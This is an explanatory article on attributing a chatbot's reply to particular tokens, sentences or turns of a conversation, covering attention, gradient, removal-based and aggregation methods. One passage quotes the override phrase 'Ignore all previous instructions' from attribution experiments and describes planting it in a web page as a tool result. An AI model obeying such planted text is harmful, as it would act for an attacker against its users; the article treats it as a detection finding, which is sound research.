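# Which part of a conversation produced a chatbot's reply? Token-level and turn-level attribution in multi-turn dialogue

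## What does it mean to attribute a reply to part of a conversation?

Context attribution means scoring the parts of a language model's input by how much they influenced something the model wrote. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem under that name, mainly for a model that answers a single query about a given text. A chatbot's input in a conversation is longer and more varied, since it includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages so far, the chatbot's earlier replies and often the output of tools such as a search engine. Attributing a reply means finding out which of these the reply, or a few words in it, depended on.

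In a short conversation about food, a user writes "I am allergic to nuts" (turn A), adds "remember, no nuts" some messages later (turn B), and then asks for a dessert (turn C). The chatbot's replies in between do not mention nuts, but its reply to turn C proposes a dessert "made without nuts". Nothing in turn C accounts for those three words. Turns A and B both contain the restriction, and either one alone might have been enough to produce them.

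### From messages to one sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot partly by training it further on text formatted as messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library for language models, describes each message as having a role, such as system, user or assistant, and content. A chat template, which comes with the model, joins the messages in order and adds special tokens that mark where each speaker begins or ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result "a single flat token sequence". For many models, the template also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue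 the user's message instead of answering.

Each developer chooses its own markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct has markers only around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B has the speaker's role in front of every message. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment that changed only the role label around a fixed text, lists each model's opening and closing markers because the same role corresponds to quite different tokens in different model families.

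Tool use fits the same scheme. The harmony format, which the open-weight gpt-oss models require, has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message. In an example from OpenAI's documentation of the format, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The model writes a line of reasoning and then a call to a weather function for Tokyo. A program runs the function and adds a tool message with the result, 20 degrees and sunny. The model then receives the entire sequence, including the call and the result, and continues it with an answer.

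The model receives the whole conversation again with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, instructs them to send the full history with each request. It adds that programmers may write the earlier assistant turns themselves. Some services now store the history on the server, so the programmer sends only the new message, but the model still receives the earlier turns, and OpenAI bills all their tokens as input. The computer doesn't have to recalculate everything, however. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) points out that the model's intermediate results at any position depend only on the text up to that position, so a computer can reuse them for another input with the same beginning. For attribution, the relevant fact is that turn A is again part of the input when the model replies to turn C.

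That holds only if turn A is still in the sequence, which can differ from the transcript on the user's screen. Under the harmony format, programmers should normally delete the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer, though they keep it while tool calls are under way. Some newer models can carry earlier reasoning forward. A conversation can also outgrow the context window, the maximum number of tokens in one request, and then some of it has to be left out. If turn A was left out, it cannot have influenced the dessert reply directly, even if it still appears in the user's transcript.

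People and the chat format divide a conversation into turns, but the model computes over tokens. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), which traces replies back through long conversations, defines a turn as a role together with a sequence of tokens. Its method calculates influence for tokens, scores whole sentences, and then derives one number per turn. It also sorts turns by origin. System and user turns come from outside, and tool results come from an external program, but the model generates assistant turns itself, based on what came before them.

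The model still has information about turn boundaries, because the markers are tokens like any others and it has learned from text that contains them. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. But no step of the calculation produces a value for turn A as a whole, so anyone who wants a score for turn A has to construct it.

### Target spans, source units and log-probability

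An attribution explains part of the reply, called the target span, by scoring pieces of the earlier context, called source units. Here the target span is "made without nuts". A source unit can be a token, a sentence or a whole turn. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly scored sentences, and their definitions allow any unbroken run of tokens in the response to be the target span.

Their set-up divides the input into a context, whose parts receive scores, and a query, which stays fixed. This division needs to change for conversations, where the latest message, turn C, acts as the query. If turn C stays fixed, no analysis can attribute the span to it, so it has to be a source unit along with turns A and B.

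Most methods measure influence as a change in the log-probability of the target span. Write y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the span and x for everything before it, which means the conversation so far and any words of the reply that precede the span. Then

log P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the log of the probability the model gives to one token of the span, given all the tokens before it. The sum of these terms carries the same information as the product of the probabilities, but avoids the tiny numbers that long products produce.

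Suppose the chatbot answers the question about Tokyo with the span "20 degrees", where "20" and "degrees" are one token each. In this example with invented numbers, the model gives "20" a probability of 0.8 and then "degrees" a probability of 0.5 when the tool result is in the input. The probability of the span is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its log-probability (with natural logarithms) is −0.223 − 0.693 = −0.916. If we delete the tool result and have the model evaluate the same words, the probability of "20" falls to 0.05 because the input no longer contains the temperature, while "degrees" stays at 0.5 because it still follows a temperature. The log-probability is now −2.996 − 0.693 = −3.689. This is a fall of 2.773, all of it from "20", so the span was sixteen times as probable with the tool result as without it.

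In this procedure, the model receives the recorded words and returns the probabilities it would have given them, rather than writing a new answer. A single span's value means little by itself, because each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long spans score low whatever caused them. The value is informative only when compared with the value for the same span under another version of the input. Methods differ in how they choose these versions, and some measure something else.

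The definition of x causes a problem when a reply restates information from earlier turns. Suppose the dessert reply had opened with "Since you are allergic to nuts". Those words would come before the target span, so they would stay in place if someone deleted turns A and B. "Made without nuts" would remain probable, and both turns would look unimportant. That finding would be correct for the span, given the words before it, but misleading about the whole reply. Including the opening words in the target span fixes this.

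### Influence and support

Researchers use "attribution" for two different relations, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution means finding a source that supports what the model wrote, and contributive attribution means finding a source that caused the model to write it. They were thinking chiefly of training documents as the contributive sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to text in the model's input and studied contributive attribution.

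Corroborative and contributive attribution can give different results. A model may misread a sentence in its input and produce a false statement. A corroborative search can then find no support for the statement, while a contributive method should point to the misread sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on systems that retrieve documents and cite them, describes the opposite case. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model answers "Berlin" from its training and then cites a document that happens to contain the same answer. The citation is correct even though the document did not contribute to the answer.

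Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether planting words from a model's answer in another passage would change its citations. They gave a small open model five passages per question and required a citation for every sentence. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the passages. Citations moved to the passage with the planted words for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims on three datasets drawn from Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on a fourth drawn from the web. The test does not measure what the second answer depended on, since the model may have copied the planted words.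 Still, a citation is poor evidence of influence if four matching words can move it away from a passage that answers the question.

A supporting passage, however relevant, can also receive a low contributive score if the model learned the same information in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation passage which correctly states that a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage changes little and the score is close to zero, even though a user would need that passage to check the answer. This problem affects personal facts less, because the training text doesn't contain this particular user's allergy.

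SynQA is a corroborative method that covers questions people ask within a dialogue. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as selecting the sentences in a reference text that fully support a given answer to a question. For example, if the question is where Michael Jordan's former team is based and the answer is "In Chicago", the correct selection is one sentence about his championships with the Chicago Bulls and another that places the Bulls in Chicago. To train a small model for this task, the researchers first picked sentences from Wikipedia and then had a large model write questions and answers that those sentences support, so the correct selection was known in advance.

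Some of this training material consists of conversational questions that build on one another. The researchers tested their model on four collections of dialogue questions, where a follow-up often makes sense only in light of earlier turns. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of selected sentences that are right with the share of right sentences that the model found. Their model, with one billion parameters, scored 91.3, 76.2, 94.0 and 90.2 out of 100. A model with seventy billion parameters and no special training for the task scored 88.1, 81.1, 83.9 and 83.5, doing better only on the second collection. These are good results for finding evidence, but they don't answer the contributive question. The procedure selects only sentences from the reference text and uses the earlier turns only to make sense of the question. It also doesn't use the model that wrote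 the answer, so it would select the same sentences if a person had written that answer.

Conversations raise a further difficulty for the corroborative approach, because much of what people type to a chatbot is requests, preferences and corrections, which a search for supporting text will tend to miss. The user's allergy, for example, is no evidence that a dessert is "made without nuts", though a recipe from a tool result could be. Turns A and B are instead reasons for the chatbot to offer such a dessert. Which turn produced a reply is therefore a question for contributive attribution.

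### The possible answers

A reply can be attributed to the latest message, to particular earlier turns, or to the conversation as a whole. The dessert reply could involve all three. It presumably proposes a dessert because of turn C, the latest message, and the phrase "made without nuts" presumably comes from turn A, turn B or both. If the reply is chatty because the whole exchange has been chatty, no single turn accounts for the tone, and deleting any one turn would make little difference to it. So the question "which turn produced this reply?" has no definite answer until someone chooses a target span.

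The result can also be that no part of the conversation mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this result when a statement comes from what the model learned in training. That is conceivable even here, since many published recipes mention nuts and allergies. Turns A and B pose a harder problem because they say nearly the same thing. Either could have much the same effect alone, and methods differ in how they divide the credit between them.

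Researchers often call a source "responsible" for a statement in the causal sense that its presence in the input made the statement more probable. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier survey which holds that tracing sources is vital for assigning ethical and legal responsibility when harm occurs. A causal finding may well be one piece of evidence in such a judgement, but it cannot replace the judgement. If the dessert turned out to contain almonds, a high score for turn A would help to explain why the chatbot wrote "made without nuts". The score would not settle whether the operator or the developer should answer for the false assurance, and nobody would blame the user for mentioning the allergy.

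## How do methods score the tokens and sentences of a conversation?

To attribute the words "made without nuts", a method must score every source unit in the conversation. Researchers get these scores from the model's attention weights, from its gradients, by removing parts of the text, or by asking the chatbot. Using attention weights or gradients requires running the model and reading its internal values. Removing text requires only the probabilities the model gives to a specified text, and asking requires only a chat window.

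### Averaging attention weights

Almost all current chatbots run on transformers, models built from a stack of layers with several attention heads in each. For every position t in the sequence, a head calculates a weight for each token i up to that position:

α(t, i) = exp(r(t, i)) / Σₖ exp(r(t, k))

Here r(t, i) is a learned score for how relevant token i is at position t, and k runs over all the tokens up to t. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head computes a value vector from each token, multiplies it by the token's weight, and adds the results. As *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) points out, information passes between tokens only in this step, so it is an obvious place to look for influence.

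The simplest method averages the weights over all heads in all layers:

score(s) = average over heads and layers of (1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ α(j, i)

Here, j runs over the n tokens of the target span, i runs over the tokens of source unit s, and α(j, i) is the weight on token i when the model generates token j. The inner sum adds the weights of all the tokens in a unit, so a long sentence tends to get more weight than a short one.

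When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite against simpler methods, average attention came close to it for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. A follow-up study, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), partly explains why averaging can fail. The researchers gave a small model a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The model correctly answered 21 yards and listed all three of his field goals. One attention head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances in the report, 27, 21 and 25. Two other heads put high weights on words with no apparent connection to the answer, and the average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

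### Why punctuation and special tokens attract attention

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive large attention weights almost regardless of the reply. Barbero and colleagues found that in Llama 405B, almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt went to the special token that marks the start of the text.

The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one, so it can't set them all to zero even when it has nothing relevant to retrieve at a given position. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the start token as a stable outlet for the surplus weight. It also reports a proposal to add a constant to the denominator of the formula for the weights, so that all the weights in a head can approach zero together.

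A large attention weight on a sink adds little to the output. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts its weight there. Otherwise it puts the weight on the start token, which has the smallest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing. With invented numbers, a weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, whereas a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. Attention averaging would score the first token four times higher, although the second contributes five times as much. Barbero and colleagues think models learn to put weight on the start token because it keeps information from mixing too much across many layers. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through the model's internal values if they had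 removed the start token.

According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), whatever token comes first can be the attention sink, even if it isn't a special token. In a chat transcript, the first token belongs to the template or the system prompt, so an attention average that includes it is likely to attribute almost any reply to the start of the conversation.

The evidence on punctuation is thinner and comes from several kinds of model. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that language tags and punctuation attract attention in a translation model regardless of their position, and that punctuation marks do so in proportion to their frequency in the training text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that what it calls boundary tokens receive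 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens. These tokens lack the extreme internal values that other researchers have linked to sinks at the first token, so the cause may be different. *What Layers When* (2025), which trained a small Llama model to skip unneeded calculations, found that the model treated the start token and punctuation as exceptionally important in all layers. It hypothesizes that such tokens serve as reference points for the boundaries of a context. If so, the markers between turns in a chat template probably attract attention too, but none of these studies measured them.

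A full stop could also hold information about the sentence before it, since the model computes the full stop's internal values from that sentence. Attention to the full stop after "I am allergic to nuts" might then reflect the allergy's influence on the reply, but a token highlight would mark only the full stop. Scoring the sentence as a unit attributes that influence to the whole sentence. Tang and colleagues give a related reason for scoring whole sentences, which is that it reduces the noise from attention spikes on punctuation and common words.

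### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, is the remedy that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose. It replaces the plain average with a weighted sum:

score(s) = Σ over heads h of θₕ · Aₕ(s)

Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to source s, averaged over the target span, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. Training uses 2,000 examples, each with a text, a question and the model's response. For each example, a program hides about half of the source tokens at random, records the probability the model gives the original response, and repeats this 32 times. It then adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the tokens left visible correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities. Training happens once per model, and scoring a new reply then requires only its attention weights.

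In tests on news summaries and questions about supplied texts, AT2 consistently predicted the effect of removing sources better than average attention and a gradient method did. It also performed about as well as a model fitted separately for each response to the results of many removals, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those trained on the task in question.

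The advantage is harder to see in conversations. Tang and colleagues applied both methods once to whole transcripts of tool-using conversations and compared the highest-scoring turns with annotated sources. With a Llama model, AT2 scored 44.8 out of 100 on one collection and average attention scored 44.3. On the other, AT2 scored 22.1 and average attention 24.4. The annotations, which language models produced, trace information back through several steps, while AT2 learned to predict the effect of removal. Still, these results give little sign that learned coefficients alone make attention work for long conversations.

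Many commercial chatbots don't expose their attention weights, so Tang and colleagues had small open models read transcripts from GPT-4.1. The scores describe how the open models process GPT-4.1's words. They are a reasonable guide to where information sits in the transcript, but they don't measure GPT-4.1 itself.

### Gradients and contrastive explanations

A model represents each input token by a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of an output with respect to that embedding gives, for each number, the rate at which the output would change if the number changed slightly. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, start from two common ways of turning this into a score. Write q(y) for the raw value (logit) that the model assigns to a possible next token y before converting it to a probability, xᵢ for the embedding of token i, and gᵢ for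 the gradient of q(y) with respect to xᵢ. Then

gradient norm: score(i) = the sum of the absolute values in gᵢ

gradient × input: score(i) = gᵢ · xᵢ

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, 2 and −1, and the gradient is 0.3 and 0.5. The gradient norm is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Gradient × input is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.1. The gradient norm measures sensitivity in any direction, while gradient × input has a sign, so it can separate tokens that favour y from tokens that count against it. Both methods need full access to the model, including the ability to run its calculations backwards.

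These methods typically err by favouring the nearest word. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking", and gradient × input usually gives the highest score to "from", the token just before it. "From" does influence the prediction, because the verb after it has to end in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking", which fit the grammar equally well.

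Yin and Neubig therefore explain a choice between two words. They pick an alternative, called the foil, and take the gradient of the difference:

g*ᵢ = gradient of [q(target) − q(foil)] with respect to xᵢ

The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so g*ᵢ measures what moves the model from one word towards the other. Anything that favours both words equally cancels out. The word "dog" stands out as a reason for "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking".

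The same method can be applied to the dessert reply. Where the chatbot wrote "without", it might have written "with". The request in turn C presumably makes both words more likely by similar amounts, so most of its effect should cancel, while turns A and B favour "without". At the word "nuts", using "gluten" as the foil could show why the reply excludes nuts in particular. The result depends on the foil, so a poorly chosen one makes the explanation less useful.

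To test the method, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo matched the expected words better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. For most scoring methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the decisive word and the predicted word. This is encouraging for conversations, where the decisive message may be thousands of tokens back, but the test used single sentences and models that are now old.

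In both studies by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the gradient norm predicted the effect of removal less well than the method they proposed. They used the ordinary gradient norm, so their results aren't evidence against contrastive gradients. But all gradient methods are limited because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the numbers in an embedding, and no rewording of a sentence about a nut allergy would make so small a change. Yin and Neubig treat gradients as a less compute-intensive way to approximate the effect of removing a word.

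### Removing sentences and fitting a model

Leave-one-out scoring takes the words out directly. The calculation with the Tokyo temperature was an instance of it:

score(s) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without s)

The method needs a separate run for every source, and it looks at each source only with all the others in place.

ContextCite instead removes random combinations of sentences. For each combination, it records the probability p that the model gives to the original span and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). This quantity, the logit of p, can take any value from minus to plus infinity, which makes it easier to fit with a straight-line model. When p is tiny, as it is for most long spans, it almost equals the log-probability. ContextCite then fits

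predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was not. The weights w are the attribution scores. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose it because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one of their examples, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

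A fit with three sentences can be done by hand. Sentence A is "I am allergic to nuts", sentence B is "remember, no nuts", and sentence D is an aside, "my sister is visiting". The request for a dessert always stays in place to keep the example small. Keeping or removing each of the three sentences gives only eight combinations, so we can use them all. The probabilities of "made without nuts" are invented.

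| Sentences present | Probability of the span | Logit | Prediction of the straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.018 | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| A, B | 0.50 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.022 | −3.8 | −2.8 |
| A, D | 0.55 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| B, D | 0.55 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| A, B, D | 0.55 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Without the penalty, each weight is the average amount by which a sentence raises the logit across the combinations of the other two. Sentence A raises the logit by 4 when B is absent and by 0 when B is present, so its weight is 2. The weight of B is likewise 2, and the weight of D is 0.2. The constant b is −3. If the program minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, the penalty lowers every weight in this design by 0.4, stopping at zero. The final scores are 1.6 for both A and B, and 0 for D.

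These scores are sensible, but the last column of the table is wrong by 1 in every row, because either A or B is enough on its own and a sum of separate effects can't represent that. The weights give A and B equal credit and don't show that the second sentence adds nothing to the first. Leave-one-out has the opposite problem here. It scores both at zero, because removing A or B alone from the full conversation changes nothing. Liu and colleagues describe ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out, which is fair when the effects of sentences add up, as they nearly did in the Antarctica example. The approximation fails when sentences duplicate each other, and people often repeat themselves in conversation.

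With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient norm, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid commands such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in the supplied text, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time. An attacker could hide such a command in a web page that reaches a chatbot as a tool result, so this is one of the more practical findings for conversations.

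Removing text introduces a typical error of its own because the shortened input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, deleting a user's message can leave two assistant messages in a row. The span's probability can then fall because the transcript is unusual, not because the model lacks the deleted information. A sentence's score can also depend on how the text is removed. ContextCite deletes the words, AT2 keeps their positions but blocks attention to them, and Yin and Neubig's erasure method replaces a token's embedding with zeros.

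### LERG: scoring pairs of words in a dialogue

*Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) introduced LERG, a method designed for dialogue, three years before ContextCite. LERG gives one score to every pair of an input segment and a response segment, which produces a grid with the words of the message along one side and the words of the response along the other.

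In the more successful of its two versions, the score of input segment i for response segment j is

Φ(i, j) = average over random subsets S of [log P(yⱼ | S and xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | S)]

S is a random selection of the other input segments, and each probability is also conditioned on the response words before yⱼ. Subtracting logarithms compares the probabilities by their ratio. If the probabilities were subtracted directly, response words with high probabilities would get large scores simply because they had more probability to lose. The scores in the whole grid add up to approximately log P(y | x) − log P(y), the total increase in the response's log probability due to the message. The method is close to computing Shapley values, which give each segment's average contribution over all the orders in which the segments could be added.

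Tuan and colleagues trained two models, one of them DialoGPT, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. They removed the highest-scoring input words and measured how much less likely the response became. On this test LERG did 12.8 per cent better than the corresponding Shapley method. They also showed people only the top-scoring 20 per cent of the words in a message and asked them to pick the right response out of four. People chose correctly 56.0 per cent of the time with LERG's words and 42.5 per cent with words from a gradient method. They chose correctly 34.8 per cent of the time with words chosen by attention, slightly less than the 36.2 per cent with random words.

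The grids contain some connections that simple word matching would miss, such as "thanks" in a response depending on "would like" in the message. But the procedure explains the probability of the reply that a person wrote in the original dialogue, not a reply by the model. Tuan and colleagues chose the human reply because a generated one is only one random sample and may contain errors that build up from word to word. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot wrote a particular sentence needs an explanation of the model's own reply, and the formula could be applied to that too.

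Researchers now mostly use methods designed for long inputs and for text that the model itself produced. Tang and colleagues list ContextCite, AT2, TracLLM and AttnTrace, and their review of earlier work doesn't mention LERG. TracLLM searches a long text for the influential passages, while AttnTrace estimates attention scores from repeated runs on random samples. These newer methods handle much longer text than LERG, but none of the four was built for dialogue, and they don't share LERG's focus on how a response relates to the message it answers.

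### When the target is a number or a name

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) return to scoring pairs of words in *TokenShapley*, but for a different reason. They argue that sentence-level attribution is too coarse when a user wants the source of a number, a year or a name. In their example, a model recommends a medicine in a sentence that mentions both migraine frequency and liver toxicity. One source sentence may account for the benefit and another for the risk, so a single citation for the whole statement could leave out either.

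TokenShapley scores context tokens by how much they help a lookup predict the reply, so it does not measure the chatbot directly. It stores every context token with a numerical representation of the words before it. For each token in the reply, it finds the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to the text that led up to that token. A context token gets a positive score only if it is identical to the reply token and helps the lookup predict it correctly. Because the lookup is simple, TokenShapley can calculate exact Shapley values quickly.

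This should work well for the "20" in "20 degrees", because the tool result contains the same number after similar words. "Made without nuts" is harder. The word "nuts" can match turns A and B, but "without" occurs in neither, so no token in them can earn positive credit for it, even though "without" is the word most important to trace back to the allergy.

On a collection in which people had marked the source passage of key words, TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5 per cent of 1,319 examples with a Llama model. A method that compares the model's internal representations found it for 83.9 per cent. The tables for this collection and a similar one don't include ContextCite, the main sentence-level method that Xiao and colleagues criticise. They did compare the two methods by removing each one's top-scoring sentences from news articles. With the Llama model, the summary's log-probability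 fell more for ContextCite with 64 removals (1.38) than for TokenShapley (1.01). The results show that TokenShapley is good at locating matching words, but they don't establish whether it is better at finding causes.

The argument for attributing small parts of a reply is still sound, but the sources can be larger. ContextCite can score whole sentences of the conversation as sources for a single number in the reply. A chatbot user who asks where a date came from would probably find "this sentence in your second message" more useful than one highlighted token.

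### Asking the chatbot

Anyone can type "Which of my messages made you leave out the nuts?" The model then produces an answer in the same way as any other reply:

answer ~ p( · | conversation, reply, question)

The symbol ~ means that software samples the answer from the model's probabilities. This procedure does not compare the probability of the reply with and without a message. The model can use its stored results from the earlier conversation, and its answer may be right, but the procedure does not guarantee that the answer draws on whatever determined the first reply. The model can also answer as an outside reader would, by looking for the message that best matches the reply.

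Any reader of the dessert conversation would name turn A or turn B, so a chatbot's correct answer there is no evidence that it can report on its own workings. Self-reports need to be tested on cases where the most plausible source is not the actual one. Khan and Bhuyan's planted-word experiment comes close to such a test, since a citation is a form of self-report. The citations in it followed the copied words, which suggests that a typical error is to choose a source because it resembles the reply. The experiment did not cover a user's own earlier messages.

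Xiao and colleagues also regard self-generated attributions as unreliable, particularly on specialist questions. They cite a 2023 study that found fabricated references in ChatGPT's answers to medical questions. Inventing a publication is a different error from naming the wrong message in a transcript, because the transcript gives the chatbot the candidates to choose from.

If the chatbot reports that turn A produced its reply, we can partly check the report by removing turn A and seeing whether "made without nuts" becomes less probable. A large fall in probability supports the report. If the probability doesn't fall, that counts against the report only if the rest of the conversation lacks the same information, and here turn B contains it.

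Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning might mention the allergy unprompted. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, it can influence the reply because it comes earlier in the sequence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on a small DeepSeek model, using sentences of such reasoning as source units. A high score for the sentence "the user can't eat nuts" would indicate that the reply depended on it. Finding out whether that sentence came from turn A or turn B would require a second attribution, with the sentence as the target span.

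## How does one get from token scores to a score for a whole turn?

Methods that score individual tokens, such as those based on attention or gradients, need an aggregation rule to reduce the token scores within a turn to a single number. The obvious rules are the sum, the mean and the maximum, and they can rank the same two turns in opposite orders. Methods that remove text can avoid choosing a rule because they can remove a whole turn at once. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) makes the same point about sentences.

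### Sum, mean and maximum

Suppose the user mentioned the nut allergy in passing, in an early 200-token message about a dinner party, and the latest 10-token message asks for a dessert. A method scores each token for its influence on the phrase "made without nuts" in the reply. In this invented example, the word "nuts" in the early message scores 0.02 and each of the other 199 tokens scores 0.001. Every token in the latest message scores 0.015.

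| Rule | Early message (200 tokens) | Latest message (10 tokens) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.219 | 0.15 | Early message |
| Mean | about 0.0011 | 0.015 | Latest message |
| Maximum | 0.02 | 0.015 | Early message |

The early message is the right answer here, since nothing in the request for a dessert accounts for leaving out nuts. But the sum ranks it first because it is long. If "nuts" had scored 0.001 like the words around it, the early message would still have totalled 0.2, which is more than 0.15. So would 200 tokens about the weather at 0.001 each. This length bias arises because each additional token adds a little to the sum, so long turns rank high whether or not they matter.

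The mean is biased towards short turns. Each unimportant token lowers it, so a decisive word counts for less in a longer turn. If the user had mentioned the allergy in a message of 10 tokens, and "nuts" and the other words had kept their scores, the mean would have been 0.0029 instead of 0.0011.

Attention weights at each position add up to one, so a turn of n tokens can't have a mean above 1/n. In the example, the latest message has 0.15 of the attention and a mean of 0.015, which leaves at most 0.85 for any other turn. A turn of more than 56 tokens couldn't reach that mean even if it received all 0.85, so a long system prompt would always rank below the latest message, whatever it contained.

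A long turn is more likely to have a high maximum by accident, although the maximum doesn't grow steadily with length. Suppose one token in a hundred gets a high score for reasons unrelated to the reply. If these accidents are independent, a turn of 10 tokens has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a turn of 200 tokens has about an 87 per cent chance. Such accidents are common with attention because punctuation and special tokens attract weight. If the 0.02 in the example had been on a full stop instead of "nuts", the maximum would still have ranked the early message first.

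Signed scores raise another problem, because tokens in the same turn can have opposite effects. A user might write "I said I was allergic to nuts, but the test came back negative". Some of these words may favour "made without nuts" while others count against it. If one token scores 0.3 and another −0.3, the sum is zero and the maximum is 0.3. The sum is better for measuring the turn's overall effect. The maximum could identify this turn as a reason for leaving out nuts, even though the turn as a whole isn't one.

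### Adding up Shapley values

In TokenShapley, Xiao and colleagues add the Shapley values of all the tokens in a source sentence, and also add over the reply tokens they want to explain. Summing suits Shapley values because the values of all the tokens add up to the total effect, so the sum for one turn is that turn's share of the total.

Even exact Shapley values can have a length bias, though. Suppose that two tokens in turn A and one token in turn B each convey the nut restriction, and that any one of the three is enough to produce the reply. The Shapley calculation adds the tokens in every possible order, and in each order the first one added gets all the credit. Each token comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3, and turn A gets 2/3 in total. If the calculation instead treats each turn as a single unit, turns A and B get 1/2 each. Summing token values therefore gives turn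 A more credit because it states the same restriction in more words. Which result is fairer depends on whether repetition within a turn should count, which can't be settled mathematically.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Researchers use different rules to combine token scores, often without much discussion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* describes a method that attributes every generated token to all the tokens before it. To score one sentence's influence on another, the method averages the token scores over every pair of tokens, one from each sentence.

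The choice of rule sometimes makes little difference. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scores whole examples within a prompt. Its main results use the sum of the token scores, and using the maximum instead gave the same overall trend for every attribution method tested. Averaging the embeddings of an example's tokens and then attributing to that average also changed little, except for gradient × input on one task. The rules may have agreed because examples in a prompt tend to be of similar length, but turns in a conversation range from "yes" to a tool result of several pages.

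The same choice of how to combine scores applies to the reply, because a method usually scores each token of the target span separately, and "made" may depend on different turns from "nuts". *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) tests two rules for combining such scores when deciding which documents to cite for a statement. The maximum selects a document if it contributes strongly to at least one token, while the mean requires a strong contribution across the tokens overall. Replacing the paper's own rule with the maximum lowered the results by between 0.69 and 19.16 per cent, and the effect of the mean depended on the dataset. Using a short target span is probably the best way to limit the effect of the combining rule, because three words have far fewer scores to combine than a whole paragraph.

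### Averaging only the strongest tokens

A compromise is to average the K highest token scores in each turn and ignore the rest:

score(turn) = (1/K) × the sum of the K highest token scores in the turn

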